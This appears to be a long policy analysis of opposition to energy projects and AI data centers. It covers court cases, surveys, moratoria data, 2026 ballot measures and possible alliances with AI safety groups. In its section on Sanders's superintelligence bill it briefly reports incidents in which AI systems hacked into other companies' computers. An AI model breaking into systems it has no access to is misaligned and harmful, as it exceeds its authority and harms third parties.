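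Famous court cases give a misleading idea of how often people fight energy projects. In *Putting Social Movements in Their Place* (2012), Doug McAdam and Hilary Boudet tried to correct this by choosing communities to study instead of protests. They looked at 20 US communities that faced large, risky energy projects, such as liquefied natural gas terminals, and found much less opposition than most research on social movements would suggest. Rachel Wright and Boudet counted movements in only 10 of 20 such communities in their paper *To Act or Not to Act* (2012).

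The researchers looked for combinations of conditions that the mobilized communities shared and the quiet ones lacked. Objective risk did not explain the difference by itself. People who already lived with a similar industry, or who badly needed jobs, were less likely to see a new project as a threat. A previous fight over another project could make residents more suspicious. People also needed the means to act on their objections, such as local organizations, and a realistic chance of influencing the decision.

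These findings are tentative because 20 communities are few for so many conditions. Even five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so most combinations had one example or none. Still, the communities that didn't mobilize are evidence that a hazardous project doesn't automatically produce opposition. Large energy projects like these generally go through an environmental review with public comments, so a formal chance to speak can't easily explain why only half the communities mobilized. However, officials may have run some reviews much better than others.

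A procedural flaw can also be a political opportunity. A defective notice can lead people to organize because it offers them a way to win, even if it does nothing to make them dislike the project. The defect then causes the lawsuit and perhaps the protest, but not people's objection to the project.

### Hoberg's resistance dilemma

Climate campaigners deliberately used local opposition to pipelines. *The Resistance Dilemma* (2021), by political scientist George Hoberg, analyzes this strategy. The climate damage from any one pipeline is spread across the world and over many decades, which makes it hard to organize around, but a spill would hit a particular river or coast. Campaigners therefore allied with landowners, coastal towns and Indigenous nations, who had a direct stake in the route and gave them access to veto points, the places in the approval process where someone can block a project.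 Keystone XL, which would have carried Canadian oil through Nebraska, faced such an alliance for more than a decade before President Biden revoked its permit in 2021.

Cutting emissions also requires a great deal of construction, and neighbors can use the same vetoes against wind farms, dams and power lines. In November 2021, for example, Maine voters tried to stop a transmission line that would bring Canadian hydropower to Massachusetts. Construction resumed only after the developer won in court. A campaigner who has long defended a community's right to refuse a pipeline is in an awkward position when another community refuses a power line.

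One objection is that pipeline campaigners didn't create these vetoes. The National Environmental Policy Act dates from 1970, and opponents in Britain were already blocking wind farms before the fight over Keystone XL began. Clean energy would have met much the same resistance if climate groups had stayed out of pipeline disputes. A weaker version of Hoberg's argument still holds, because campaigners who rely on a veto will find it harder to support limiting it.

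Hoberg's critics can also point out that the opponents' claims differ. Unlike a homeowner's wish to keep a view, a First Nation's right to consultation has a constitutional basis. A government could speed up wind farm approvals by limiting lawsuits over minor errors while leaving Indigenous rights intact. Local opponents are also selective. Someone who fights a pipeline may welcome turbines, as most wind farm neighbors in the national US survey did.

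It is also unclear how much blocking pipelines helped the climate. Producers can send some of the oil by rail or through another pipeline, and Trans Mountain went ahead. If blocking a pipeline mostly reroutes the oil, the alliance looks worse than Hoberg suggests, because campaigners strengthened local vetoes for little climate benefit.

The dilemma seems most serious for rules that anyone can invoke against any project. Virginia's public notice requirements are a good example. The judges who voided a data center rezoning under these requirements stressed that they would apply them the same way to any other land use. AI safety groups that ally with data center neighbors would have to consider which other projects their allies' victories might stop.

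### Digital Gateway and the missing newspaper notice

The Prince William Digital Gateway was a plan for as many as 37 data centers beside the Manassas battlefield in Northern Virginia. With about 22 million square feet of floor space, it would have been roughly 24 times the size of Google's planned campus in Botetourt. The county board approved the project's three rezonings in December 2023 by a vote of 4 to 3, with one abstention, though its planning commission and staff had recommended rejecting them.

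The outcome of *Board of County Supervisors v. Oak Valley Homeowners Association* (Judge Raphael, 2026) depended on an unconfirmed order for a newspaper notice. The county planned to publish notices in The Washington Post on November 28 and December 5 for a hearing on December 12. The newspaper asked the board's clerk to confirm the order by 3 p.m. the next day, but she did not. When the first notice did not appear, the county ran notices on December 2, 5 and 9 instead.

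State law required two notices at least six days apart, and the county's ordinance required at least five days between the second notice and the hearing. The notices of December 2 and 5 were only three days apart. Those of December 2 and 9 were far enough apart, but the later one appeared only three days before the hearing. A hearing on December 14 would have met both requirements. A separate problem was that the public couldn't examine the draft ordinances until December 7, after the first two notices had run.

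The day before the hearing, a lawyer for some of the opponents warned the board about the notices and asked it to postpone the hearing. The board voted five to three against postponing it. Waiting until January would have been risky for the project's supporters, because the board's chair had lost her party's primary and new members were about to take office.

The board then held a 27-hour meeting with more than 17 hours of public comment. Opponents had plenty of opportunity to speak, though the process may have had other flaws. Seven of the ten plaintiffs the trial judge allowed to sue either knew about the hearing or took part in it. The Court of Appeals held that this didn't matter, because the newspaper rules protect the whole public and anyone with standing (a concrete harm of their own) can enforce them.

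To prove standing, the residents had to describe the harm they expected. Jeffrey Jensen worried about his drinking water and the 25 beehives on his property. Gabrielle Pyle feared that the noise would distress her autistic son and stop him from swimming in the family's pool. Jose Medina, who had bought his land to raise polo horses, thought the noise would disturb them. These fears gave the residents standing but had no bearing on whether the notices were valid. The judges also took no position on data centers, since a court does not review the "propriety, wisdom, necessity and expediency" of legislation.

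The plaintiffs in an earlier lawsuit came closer to complaining that they had been ignored. They argued that board members had a legal duty to "listen to and consider" public comments before the 2022 vote that changed the county's plan to allow data centers in the area. The court rejected that claim in 2025, so under Virginia law residents could void a decision because a notice was late, but not because officials hadn't listened to them.

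Opponents' statements outside court also concern the project more than the notices. Chap Petersen, a lawyer for one group of plaintiffs, told Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2026) that it was extraordinary to approve such heavy industrial use in a farming area next to two Civil War battlefields. Elena Schlossberg, who leads a local coalition against data centers, calls herself a "NOTE," for "Not Over There, Either" (Nazaryan, *The Fight Over Data Centers*, *Sierra*, 2025). She would presumably have opposed the project even if the hearing had been properly advertised.

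### The end of Digital Gateway

The trial judge voided the rezonings in August 2025, and the Court of Appeals unanimously agreed on March 31, 2026. The county and Compass, one of the two developers, gave up in April. QTS, the other developer, withdrew its appeal to the Virginia Supreme Court on July 2 and ended the project, according to Potomac Local News' *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (2026).

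The ruling left the 2022 plan change in place, so the developers could have applied again and the county could have advertised the hearing correctly. But voters had replaced the supervisors who supported the project. Betsy Merritt of the National Trust for Historic Preservation said that the new board would not have approved it, and that public opposition was "ultimately what killed the project itself" (All Virginia News, *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future*, 2026). Her organization supported the residents in court, which may have influenced her view, but the county's later votes support it. Five days after QTS withdrew, the board rejected another data center campus in the same part of the county after hours of public debate (Potomac Local News, *Prince William Board Rejects Dulles South Data Center Proposal in Gainesville*, 2026). In September it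 voted unanimously to end automatic approvals for data centers (Lewis, *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*).

The faulty notices still mattered, because the developers might otherwise have kept rezonings that the old board had granted and the new board opposed. As with Northern Gateway, the court reopened a decision after the people in power had changed.

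### Testing opposition by correcting the procedure

These cases suggest a test. If officials correct the procedure, leave the project unchanged and still face equally strong opposition, the procedural complaint was not its main cause. None of the four cases meets these conditions exactly.

| Project | Did officials correct the procedure? | What else changed | Opposition afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
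| Northern Gateway | No | A new government opposed the project | No test, because the government rejected it |
| Trans Mountain | Yes, according to the court | New conditions, and agreements with some First Nations | Several First Nations sued again |
| Dakota Access | Only partly by 2020, according to the judge | The pipeline had started operating | The tribe continued its lawsuit |
| Digital Gateway | No | Voters replaced the project's supporters | No test, because the developers withdrew |

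Trans Mountain comes closest, and it suggests that opponents objected to the project itself more than to the procedure. But the people who sue a second time are the most determined opponents, so we can't tell from their persistence how many others accepted the project. It would also be hard to interpret a drop in opposition after officials fix a notice. Opponents may stop organizing because they have lost their best legal argument or run out of money, even though they dislike the project as much as ever. Counting lawsuits or protesters would then exaggerate how much the procedure had mattered to them.

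The test also doesn't show whether a procedural complaint was justified. A First Nation is entitled to proper consultation on a pipeline even if it opposes the project just as strongly afterward. Likewise, a county's residents are entitled to have the open-meetings law followed even if that doesn't change their minds. In Botetourt, Megan Rhyne, director of the Virginia Coalition for Open Government, was glad that the judge had refused to treat the county's violations as merely technical.

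The new hearing in Botetourt may allow a better test than any of the pipelines did, if researchers survey the same residents before and after it.

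## Whether data centers are opposed as local projects or as AI

A new hearing in Botetourt might show whether residents object to Google's campus or to how the county approved it, but not whether those who object to the campus see it as an industrial building that uses a lot of water or as part of the AI industry. Two surveys that compared data centers with other large facilities reached opposite conclusions about whether the industrial or the AI objection matters more.

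### Two comparisons with other facilities

In November 2025 the Harvard political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere used the polling company YouGov to ask 1,000 Americans whether they would support or oppose four kinds of large facility in their area. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports the average answers on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). A data center averaged 0.51, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.61 for an e-commerce warehouse, 0.57 for a car factory and 0.37 for a petrochemical plant.

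Two-thirds of respondents expected a data center to raise electricity prices and 58% expected more pollution, but nearly two-thirds expected long-term jobs and about as many expected economic growth. Their expectations about quality of life in the community were nearly three times as important as any of these four in predicting support. People who expected electricity prices to fall were 36 percentage points more likely to support a data center than people who expected them to rise, but about half of that difference disappeared when Ansolabehere took the other four effects into account. He concluded that people judge data centers "the way they judge other big industrial projects nearby."

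"Quality of life" is a broad category, though. It covers noise and traffic, but someone who thinks AI is bad for society could also expect an AI data center to make the town worse. People who already dislike a project will probably say it would make life worse, whatever their reason. None of the five effects concerned AI, so the analysis could not have found that views of AI mattered, even if they did.

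The University of Virginia's National Security Institute ran a randomized experiment in 2026 that compared data centers with distribution warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. It concluded that people weigh the pros and cons of the other three facilities, but with data centers they are "passing judgment on the AI industry at large." The institute's overview gives no effect sizes, so the strength of this pattern is unclear.

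Randomly assigning people to consider a data center or a landfill can show that they react differently to the two, but it can't show why, because researchers can't randomly assign opinions of the AI industry. If people who dislike the industry are more opposed to data centers, that is still a correlation, and anger about a local project may have turned some of them against the companies behind it. Judging a whole industry by its buildings isn't unique to AI, since people living near wind farms did something similar.

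### Whether time, wording or method explains the difference

Opinion changed quickly, so Ansolabehere's neutral score was probably out of date by the time of the Virginia experiment. In surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, opposition to a local data center rose from 49% in March to 61% among 1,320 adults in June and July, while support fell from 21% to 14%. Opinion in Virginia changed even more, over a longer period. In 2023, 69% of the state's voters said they would be comfortable with a new data center in their community. The Spokesman-Review reports a striking drop when pollsters repeated the question in 2026, including in regions far from the state's main cluster of data centers.

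People turned against data centers while their views of AI barely moved in the Annenberg surveys, so a change in views of AI probably doesn't explain the shift. In the spring, 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, and in the summer 39% did, a difference that was not statistically significant. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at about 68%.

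This counts against AI as the cause of the rise, but it doesn't rule it out. People who already disliked AI may have learned during 2026 to associate data centers with it. With invented numbers, suppose that 40% of the public disliked AI throughout:

| Share opposed to a local data center (invented numbers) | March | July, if only people who dislike AI changed | July, if everyone changed equally |
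|---|---|---|---|
| People who dislike AI (40% of the public) | 55% | 85% | 67% |
| Everyone else (60%) | 45% | 45% | 57% |
| Whole public | 49% | 61% | 61% |

Both explanations produce Annenberg's totals without any change in opinions of AI. In the first, the whole rise comes from dislike of AI, and in the second it comes from something else, such as news about power bills.

Annenberg's figures on AI use offer a rough test of whether only people who dislike AI changed their views on data centers or everyone did. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Given that 25-point gap and the table's numbers, opposition to data centers should be 10 points higher among nonusers in the first case and 2.5 points higher in the second. The actual difference was 4 points (64% against 60%), closer to the second prediction.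 But the survey had only about 280 nonusers and 450 heavy users, so chance alone could shift the difference by about seven points either way. Heavy users may also be younger, and adults under 30 were the most opposed to data centers, at 70%, so age could hide a stronger link with views of AI. Annenberg could settle much of this by publishing, for both surveys, opposition to data centers separately for people with positive and negative views of AI.

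Wording seems an equally natural explanation, but the word "AI" may have had no effect. As reported, Ansolabehere asked about "a data center," while Gallup asked about one to support AI. Gallup found 71% opposed in March 2026, compared with 49% in Annenberg's survey at about the same time. But Gallup asked people to favor or oppose a data center, while Annenberg also let them say they did neither. Among people who took a side in Annenberg's spring survey, 70% were opposed (49 out of 70 percentage points), almost the same as Gallup's figure, so the neutral option could explain the gap.

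Differences in method probably explain most of the disagreement about motives. Ansolabehere asked only about local effects and found that they mattered. The Virginia researchers looked for what distinguishes data centers from other facilities, and AI is an obvious candidate. Both could be right, because people can support data centers and car factories about equally on average but have different reasons for their views of each.

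By August 2026, the public no longer seemed to see data centers as ordinary industrial projects. *Data centers are Americans' least favored development, poll finds*, from Route Fifty (2026), reports that data centers had the least support of ten kinds of development, with 26% in favor and 46% opposed. The poll was conducted by the consultancy Public First and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. Data centers ranked below power plants, which also bring noise and pollution, so physical burdens alone are unlikely to explain the opposition, though a power plant's neighbors may feel they need the electricity. ITIF favors building data centers and reports that its president compares them to highways in the age of the automobile.

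### Opposition away from any project

People with no project nearby have no local hearing to resent, so their opposition must have another source. *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally are fighting a losing battle* (Bove, 2026) reports that only 8% of opponents in Milltown Partners' June 2026 poll lived near a data center. It also reports that 8% of all respondents were sure they had one near their home. If both figures are right, opponents are no more likely than respondents overall to live near a data center. Pew likewise found that living close to one made little difference to people's views.

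Pew estimates that 38% of Americans live within five miles of a data center, so most people who live near one may not know it. The 8% also leaves out people who live near a proposed data center, who are the most likely to have a procedural grievance.

People who live far from a data center can't be opposing it out of anger at their own county board, but that doesn't show they are thinking about AI. A utility can spread the cost of new power lines across a whole region, and most of the reasons opponents gave Gallup concerned resources, bills and pollution. People can also resent how officials treated another town. In 43 of 236 counties in the study described next, local news outlets had carried stories about data center disputes before the county's own first project became public, and some of those stories may have been about disputes elsewhere.

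### Counties that acted without a project

In *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, Miklian (2026) matched 2,191 data center projects to 603 moratoria and other restrictions that local governments adopted between January 2017 and October 2026, 534 of them in 2026. A county counts as having adopted a restriction if any government inside it did, including a town or township. The table divides the 445 counties that adopted restrictions by whether they had a project when they first did so.

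| Project history at first restriction | Counties | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No project on record at any time | 256 | 57.5% |
| Project announced by then | 147 | 33.0% |
| Order unclear | 33 | 7.4% |
| Projects announced only afterward | 9 | 2.0% |

More than half of the counties that adopted a restriction had no known project, so a bad local process can't easily explain their decisions. But counties without projects are also far more numerous, and only 10% of them (256 of 2,519) adopted a restriction, compared with 27% of counties with a project (189 of 703). Counties with a project were therefore about 2.6 times as likely to adopt a restriction.

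Some of the 256 may have had a project that was not yet public. Miklian's inventory relies on project directories and federal permit records, so it would probably omit a plan that officials were still keeping confidential in October 2026. A council may also have acted because of a dispute in a neighboring community, or to write its rules before a developer arrived. It could have done so for any of these reasons without objecting to AI. A council protecting an aquifer could adopt the same moratorium as one trying to slow down AI.

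Counties that did have a project usually acted soon after its announcement or not at all. Counties rarely adopted a first restriction before an announcement or without one. The whole sample had about one adoption for every 1,000 months of county records. In the announcement month and the five months after it, the monthly adoption rate was 1.76 percentage points higher, or about one extra county in ten over the half-year. From the sixth to the eleventh month, the increase was only 0.38 points.

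Miklian also looked at how much warning residents had. In 15 of the 191 counties searched, journalists reported the date of an upcoming hearing, vote or meeting, with a median of 12 days' notice. Residents took part in 11 of those counties. The median describes only counties where a reporter gave the date, and places without such coverage may have had less warning.

News coverage was associated with more citizen action but not with more restrictions. By the month of the announcement, Miklian's sources recorded citizen action in 22 of 95 counties where local or regional journalists had covered the project, and in 9 of 96 where they had not. Over the next five months, 11 of 82 counties with coverage and 10 of 82 without it adopted their first restriction. If late discovery by itself made people much more hostile, the counties without coverage might have adopted more restrictions. The numbers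 are too small to exclude a moderate effect, and coverage could have opposing effects, reducing surprise but also helping opponents organize.

Restrictions may also spread between counties through shared opposition groups. In Waterloo, Iowa, the city council paused data centers seven weeks after Iowa Public Radio reported a pause in another county. Waterloo residents had pushed for the pause when they discovered that the city had already made a developer an offer that included tax breaks and land for one dollar. They objected to both the secrecy and the cost. The paper's abstract describes a strong spillover between neighbors. However, the estimate for neighboring counties that share a group is 5.76 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval from −1.22 to 12.73, so Miklian calls that test inconclusive in the body of the paper.

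### Whether early restrictions stopped construction

By October 2026, builders had started work on 16% of projects (18 of 110) in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of a project's announcement, compared with 47% of other projects (370 of 788). Much of the gap exists because companies announced 86 of the 110 projects in 2026, which left at most ten months to break ground.

Miklian therefore compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for their reported size. The difference in construction starts shrank from about 31 percentage points to 7.89, with a 95% interval from 16.75 points fewer starts to 1.99 points more. The interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with early restrictions having no effect on construction. The abstract omits this result and presents acting within six months as the mark of "successful resisters."

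The effect also appeared mainly in counties where no source recorded any earlier opposition, although Miklian expected restrictions to work best where residents had already organized. One of 39 projects had started in the counties with no recorded opposition, compared with 17 of 71 in the organized counties. After adjustment, the rate of starts was 20.16 percentage points lower in the first group than in counties without early restrictions, but almost the same in the organized counties (1.35 points lower).

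A likely explanation is that people organize when a company files for a permit, and by then a moratorium on new applications is too late to stop that project. Birmingham, Alabama, paused large data centers for 180 days in March 2026 but let two projects already in permitting continue under the old rules. Independence, Missouri, exempted a project by the AI infrastructure company Nebius that was already under review, so residents could win the vote without stopping the project they had organized against.

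The records also have serious gaps. When Miklian had AI models check 100 entries from the main tracker of opposition groups against their sources, the sources fully supported the named group in only seven cases and partly in ten. Projects with no recorded opposition may often have faced opposition that nobody recorded. Of 24 canceled projects in counties with early restrictions, ten had a cancellation date before the restriction, so it can't have caused those cancellations.

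### Votes on data centers in November 2026

A referendum, unlike a hearing, gives residents the power to decide. If people mainly resented being shut out, some should have been willing to approve data centers once the choice was theirs. But Miklian counts 42 ballot questions in 39 places on November 3, 2026, and voters chose the restrictive side every time, with between 60.1% and 88.3% of the vote. Of the 38 places Miklian could match to the 2024 presidential results, 29 had voted Republican.

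Other counts include one win for the industry. CNBC found 41 measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), and Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, writing for the news outlet Capital B, reported the exception in Harwood, North Dakota. Ballotpedia, which tracks elections, also counted 41. Its breakdown, in Bonatesta (2026), *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*, makes a comparison with Miklian possible:

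| Result | Miklian | Ballotpedia |
|---|---|---|
| Approved restrictions, binding | 26 | 25 |
| Approved statements of opposition or support for restrictions, advisory | 3 | 2 |
| Defeated permissions, rezonings or agreements | 6 | 6 |
| Defeated statements of support for data centers, advisory | 7 | 7 |
| Defeated review requirement (Harwood) | Not included | 1 |
| Total | 42 | 41 |

Miklian counted only questions specifically about data centers. Harwood's measure covered any large industrial project, which would explain why Miklian left it out. Excluding Harwood, Miklian's total is higher than Ballotpedia's by one binding measure and one advisory measure. The lists must differ in other ways, because Miklian's questions come from eight states and Ballotpedia's from ten. Fortune counted 45 measures, again with one exception, according to Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor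 of Data Centers* (2026). The counts differ in which measures they include, but the overall result is the same.

Seventeen of the 27 restrictions that voters approved, by Ballotpedia's count, were full or partial bans, which someone who only wanted a proper hearing had no need to support. Only two measures, in Grove City, Ohio, and Janesville, Wisconsin, mainly gave voters a say over later projects.

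Still, this was an imperfect test of whether process matters. Many towns voted after months of argument, and a resident who felt deceived could use the ballot to punish the council or the developer. Even a fair vote may come too late to restore that resident's trust. The towns were also not typical. Byrne (2026) reports in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* that 31 of the 38 measures Ballotpedia had listed by September came from citizen petitions, so they were in places where opponents had already organized. Few ballots offered a particular project with its water, power and tax terms, which a cautious voter might have approved.

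The choice of towns probably didn't change the result much in Ohio, which had about half the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October university poll in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers, compared with a median vote of 77.2% for the restrictive side across Miklian's questions.

The text of the measures can't show whether voters were thinking about AI. Several Ohio towns banned data centers above 25 megawatts, and Grove City's rule applies to projects that use more than a set amount of land, electricity or water. Local governments have authority over land and utilities, so a campaigner would have written much the same limits whether the goal was to slow AI or to protect a well.

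### The exceptions in Harwood and Clarksville

Harwood's voters rejected, by 325 votes to 105, the most purely procedural measure on any of these ballots. It would have required an independent technical review, more public information, at least one hearing and written findings supported by "substantial" evidence for large projects, according to Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. The town had an obvious procedural grievance, since Applied Digital's project there became public in August 2025 and the council approved it the next month.

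The measure did poorly, which suggests that process was not what mattered most to Harwood's residents, but the result has other possible explanations. The measure would not have affected the existing project, so it offered nothing to people angry about that one. The mayor said the requirements would burden a small city and could deter other businesses. Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026) reports that the regional chamber of commerce helped pay for mailers against the measure. Mike Swartz, who campaigned for it, says the ballot summary made it sound so burdensome that he would probably have voted no if he had read only that.

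The industry won again on December 1, when voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center, according to *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (Platt, 2026). Residents had forced the vote by petition after the city council approved the bonds in July. But the company, Serverfarm, had already started building, and the referendum was about the financing, not whether the data center should exist, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026). In both Harwood and Clarksville, the project was already under way when people voted, which may have made a no vote seem less useful. On December 15, before construction begins on a planned data center, Mandan, North Dakota, will vote on whether to ban large ones.

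### Opposition to AI without water or power

Cities have also turned against license plate readers, which opponents have no reason to criticize over water or power. Several have ended contracts with Flock Safety, which sells police departments the cameras and software that identifies vehicles. Evanston, Illinois, did so in 2025 after a state audit found that Flock had given federal border agents access to data from Illinois cameras. Reason's *Midterms 2026* (2026) notes that voters also rejected license plate readers in November.

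The backlash therefore doesn't depend on a building's physical burdens. But the Flock disputes are mostly about surveillance and who can see the data, and a person who wants the cameras removed may not object to chatbots or data centers. The Evanston complaint was also partly procedural, because the data went to an agency that residents had not agreed to share it with.

People whose work involves talking to opponents offer more direct evidence about motive. Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC whose focus groups discussed Trump's dividend, also describes voters who see slowing data centers as a way to slow AI. Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at Data Center Watch, told Bove that when people oppose data centers without having one nearby, "what they oppose is AI." These accounts show that some voters make the connection, but not how many. Focus groups are small and follow a moderator's questions.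 Guardrails Alliance is also a Democratic-aligned opponent of the AI industry, so it benefits if politicians believe that local anger is really about AI.

Even people who object to AI itself may not think it is dangerous. Nazaryan reports that Elena Schlossberg, the Virginia organizer who says "Not Over There, Either," asks whether a Netflix suggestion from ChatGPT is worth the damage that data centers do. She argues that the benefit is too trivial to justify the local harm. A more useful AI might change her answer, but it would further worry someone who fears losing control of the technology.

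A survey experiment could test whether people oppose data centers as local projects or as AI by describing the same campus to everyone, with the same water use, power lines and jobs, and varying only what the computers do. One group would read that they run chatbots, another that they use AI for medical research, and a third that they store bank records. Medical research is included because it is the only one of 13 areas in which more of Annenberg's respondents expected AI to do good than harm. If opposition were equally strong in all three groups, people would be objecting to the building. If it were lower only for bank records, they would be objecting to AI in general. If it were also lower for medical research, they would be objecting to particular uses of AI.

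## Whether AI safety groups should ally with local opponents

AI safety groups, which mainly aim to prevent severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI, have far fewer active supporters than the opposition to data centers. About 200 people attended a March 2026 protest in San Francisco, which Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* calls the largest AI safety protest in US history. Six months earlier, hundreds had come to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, a community of about 8,000, to oppose one data center. An alliance could bring safety groups more supporters. But local opponents who object to the data center and not to AI may lose interest once the company builds it somewhere else.

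### What each group wants

Data Center Watch counted 833 organized groups opposing data centers in 49 states in early 2026, according to Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash*. Local opponents usually object to a particular site. *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (Mickle, 2026) describes Bart and Amy Snyder, farmers in Wolcott, Indiana, who feared that a data center 300 yards from their home would drain the aquifer and started a campaign to unseat three county officials who had supported it.

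Environmental organizations object to the industry's total use of water and power, so moving a project elsewhere doesn't satisfy them. Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech’s AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a coalition that wants national action. One member, Citizens Action Coalition, has helped communities stop at least a dozen projects in Indiana and organized 27 groups to call for a statewide moratorium. In December 2025, more than 230 environmental and community groups sent a joint letter to Congress, according to *As Towns and Cities Fight Off Data Centers, Calls Grow*.

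Unions have focused on how employers use AI. After the Hollywood strikes of 2023, actors gained control over digital copies of themselves, and studios agreed not to replace writers with AI. Brian Merchant, who writes a newsletter about technology and labor, told Understanding AI that the head of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, probably couldn't say clearly what the federation wants from AI policy.

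Populists on the left and right want to curb the companies' power. Brookings quotes Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren making nearly the same complaint about it. AI safety groups mainly want to prevent people from losing control of advanced AI or using it to cause a catastrophe. Some call for a pause and others for rules on the most powerful models.

The table simplifies these positions to show where they conflict.

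| Group | Would strict safety rules for AI models be enough? | Would moving the data center to another state be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Residents' groups | No, the local harm remains | Yes, for many |
| Environmental organizations | No, it still uses water and power | No |
| Unions | Only if the rules also protect jobs | No |
| Populists | Only if the rules also limit the companies' power | No |
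| AI safety groups | Yes, for many | No |

All five could support slower building, more disclosure and outside oversight, but they would disagree about the details. For example, a resident wants to see the water contract, while a safety group wants to know whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon. A law could require one of these disclosures without the other.

### Two bills and a lawsuit

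Senator Bernie Sanders has tried to unite these groups. On March 25, 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt data center construction nationwide until Congress passes laws ensuring that AI is safe and effective, that workers share in the economic gains, and that data centers do not raise utility prices or harm communities or the environment (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards.

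This bill would give residents an immediate halt to expansion and safety groups bargaining power, because companies could not expand until Congress acted. The allies could still split over when to lift the moratorium. If Congress offered strict rules for AI models but did nothing about electricity bills, many safety groups would want to accept and many residents would not. The bill had almost no chance in a Republican Congress, and one forecaster quoted by Understanding AI put its chances at "less than zero." But Hawley said it addressed "the real concern people have."

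Sanders's second bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is entirely about AI. He and Representative Greg Casar announced it on September 3, 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, justifies these measures partly by citing recent incidents in which AI systems hacked into other companies' computers. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty."

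*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. Some existing models arguably meet that definition, so a court or the new agency would have to decide how much the ban covered. The summary lists no provisions on water, power bills or land. A company could still build a data center for ordinary cloud computing, and people living nearby would have the same worries about their wells.

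Another combination of groups came together in a lawsuit on November 12, when four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, describes them as online safety and consumer groups. They accuse the companies of violating California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems. They also say, probably to show that they have standing, that the threat from AI forced them to divert resources from other work.

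According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits' complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including developing superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI. No court had ruled on the claims when the groups filed the complaint. Public Citizen also campaigns on data centers, but no residents' group joined the suit. Safety advocates can therefore find allies on AI itself without taking a side in a zoning dispute.

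### How safety groups have approached the backlash

Safety groups long preferred research and private meetings to public campaigns, and some of their protests still aim to persuade industry insiders. Michaël Trazzi, who organized the San Francisco protest, chose a demand that AI companies' leaders and employees might accept, which was that each company pause if every other company did too. He told Understanding AI that he had not tried to hold the largest protest possible. In September 2025, he had gone on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office with the same demand. Four months later, a journalist asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would advocate such a pause, and he answered, "I think so," though the hunger strike may have had nothing to do with his answer.

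Other safety advocates have worked with the left. In February 2026 Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. The same month, the campaign group PauseAI held a protest in Britain with the left-leaning group Pull the Plug. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who shares PauseAI's fears, thought most of the speeches were "frankly dumb" and disliked the "generic lefty anti-big-tech" mood. He wrote that he was willing to ally with people he disagreed with, but didn't feel the other group was cooperating.

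Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the AI safeguards campaign group Public First Action, has used the moratorium as a warning. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the White House was taking a risk by offering only limited regulation, because if that failed, "plan B is Bernie at the moment." A safety group can make this argument without joining the campaign against data centers, as long as officials believe the campaign might succeed.

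Carson and Sanders also backed rival candidates in a North Carolina primary in March. Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, and a super PAC led by Carson supported Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won.

### The case for an alliance

Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group that organizes people concerned about AI, argues that safety groups need allies to match the industry's money and political influence. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he says that hundreds of people won't come to a protest about extinction, but they will come to one about jobs, surveillance, children or data centers. He sees these issues as symptoms of one problem, which is that a few unaccountable investors and executives have too much power. He adds that people who complain about the symptoms may also worry about the larger danger. "It doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet," he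 says, referring to the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction risk but thinks safety groups must take "side roads" to that issue by approaching parents who worry about chatbots and neighbors who worry about data centers. A poll cited by Transformer gives him some support, because existential risk came last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group.

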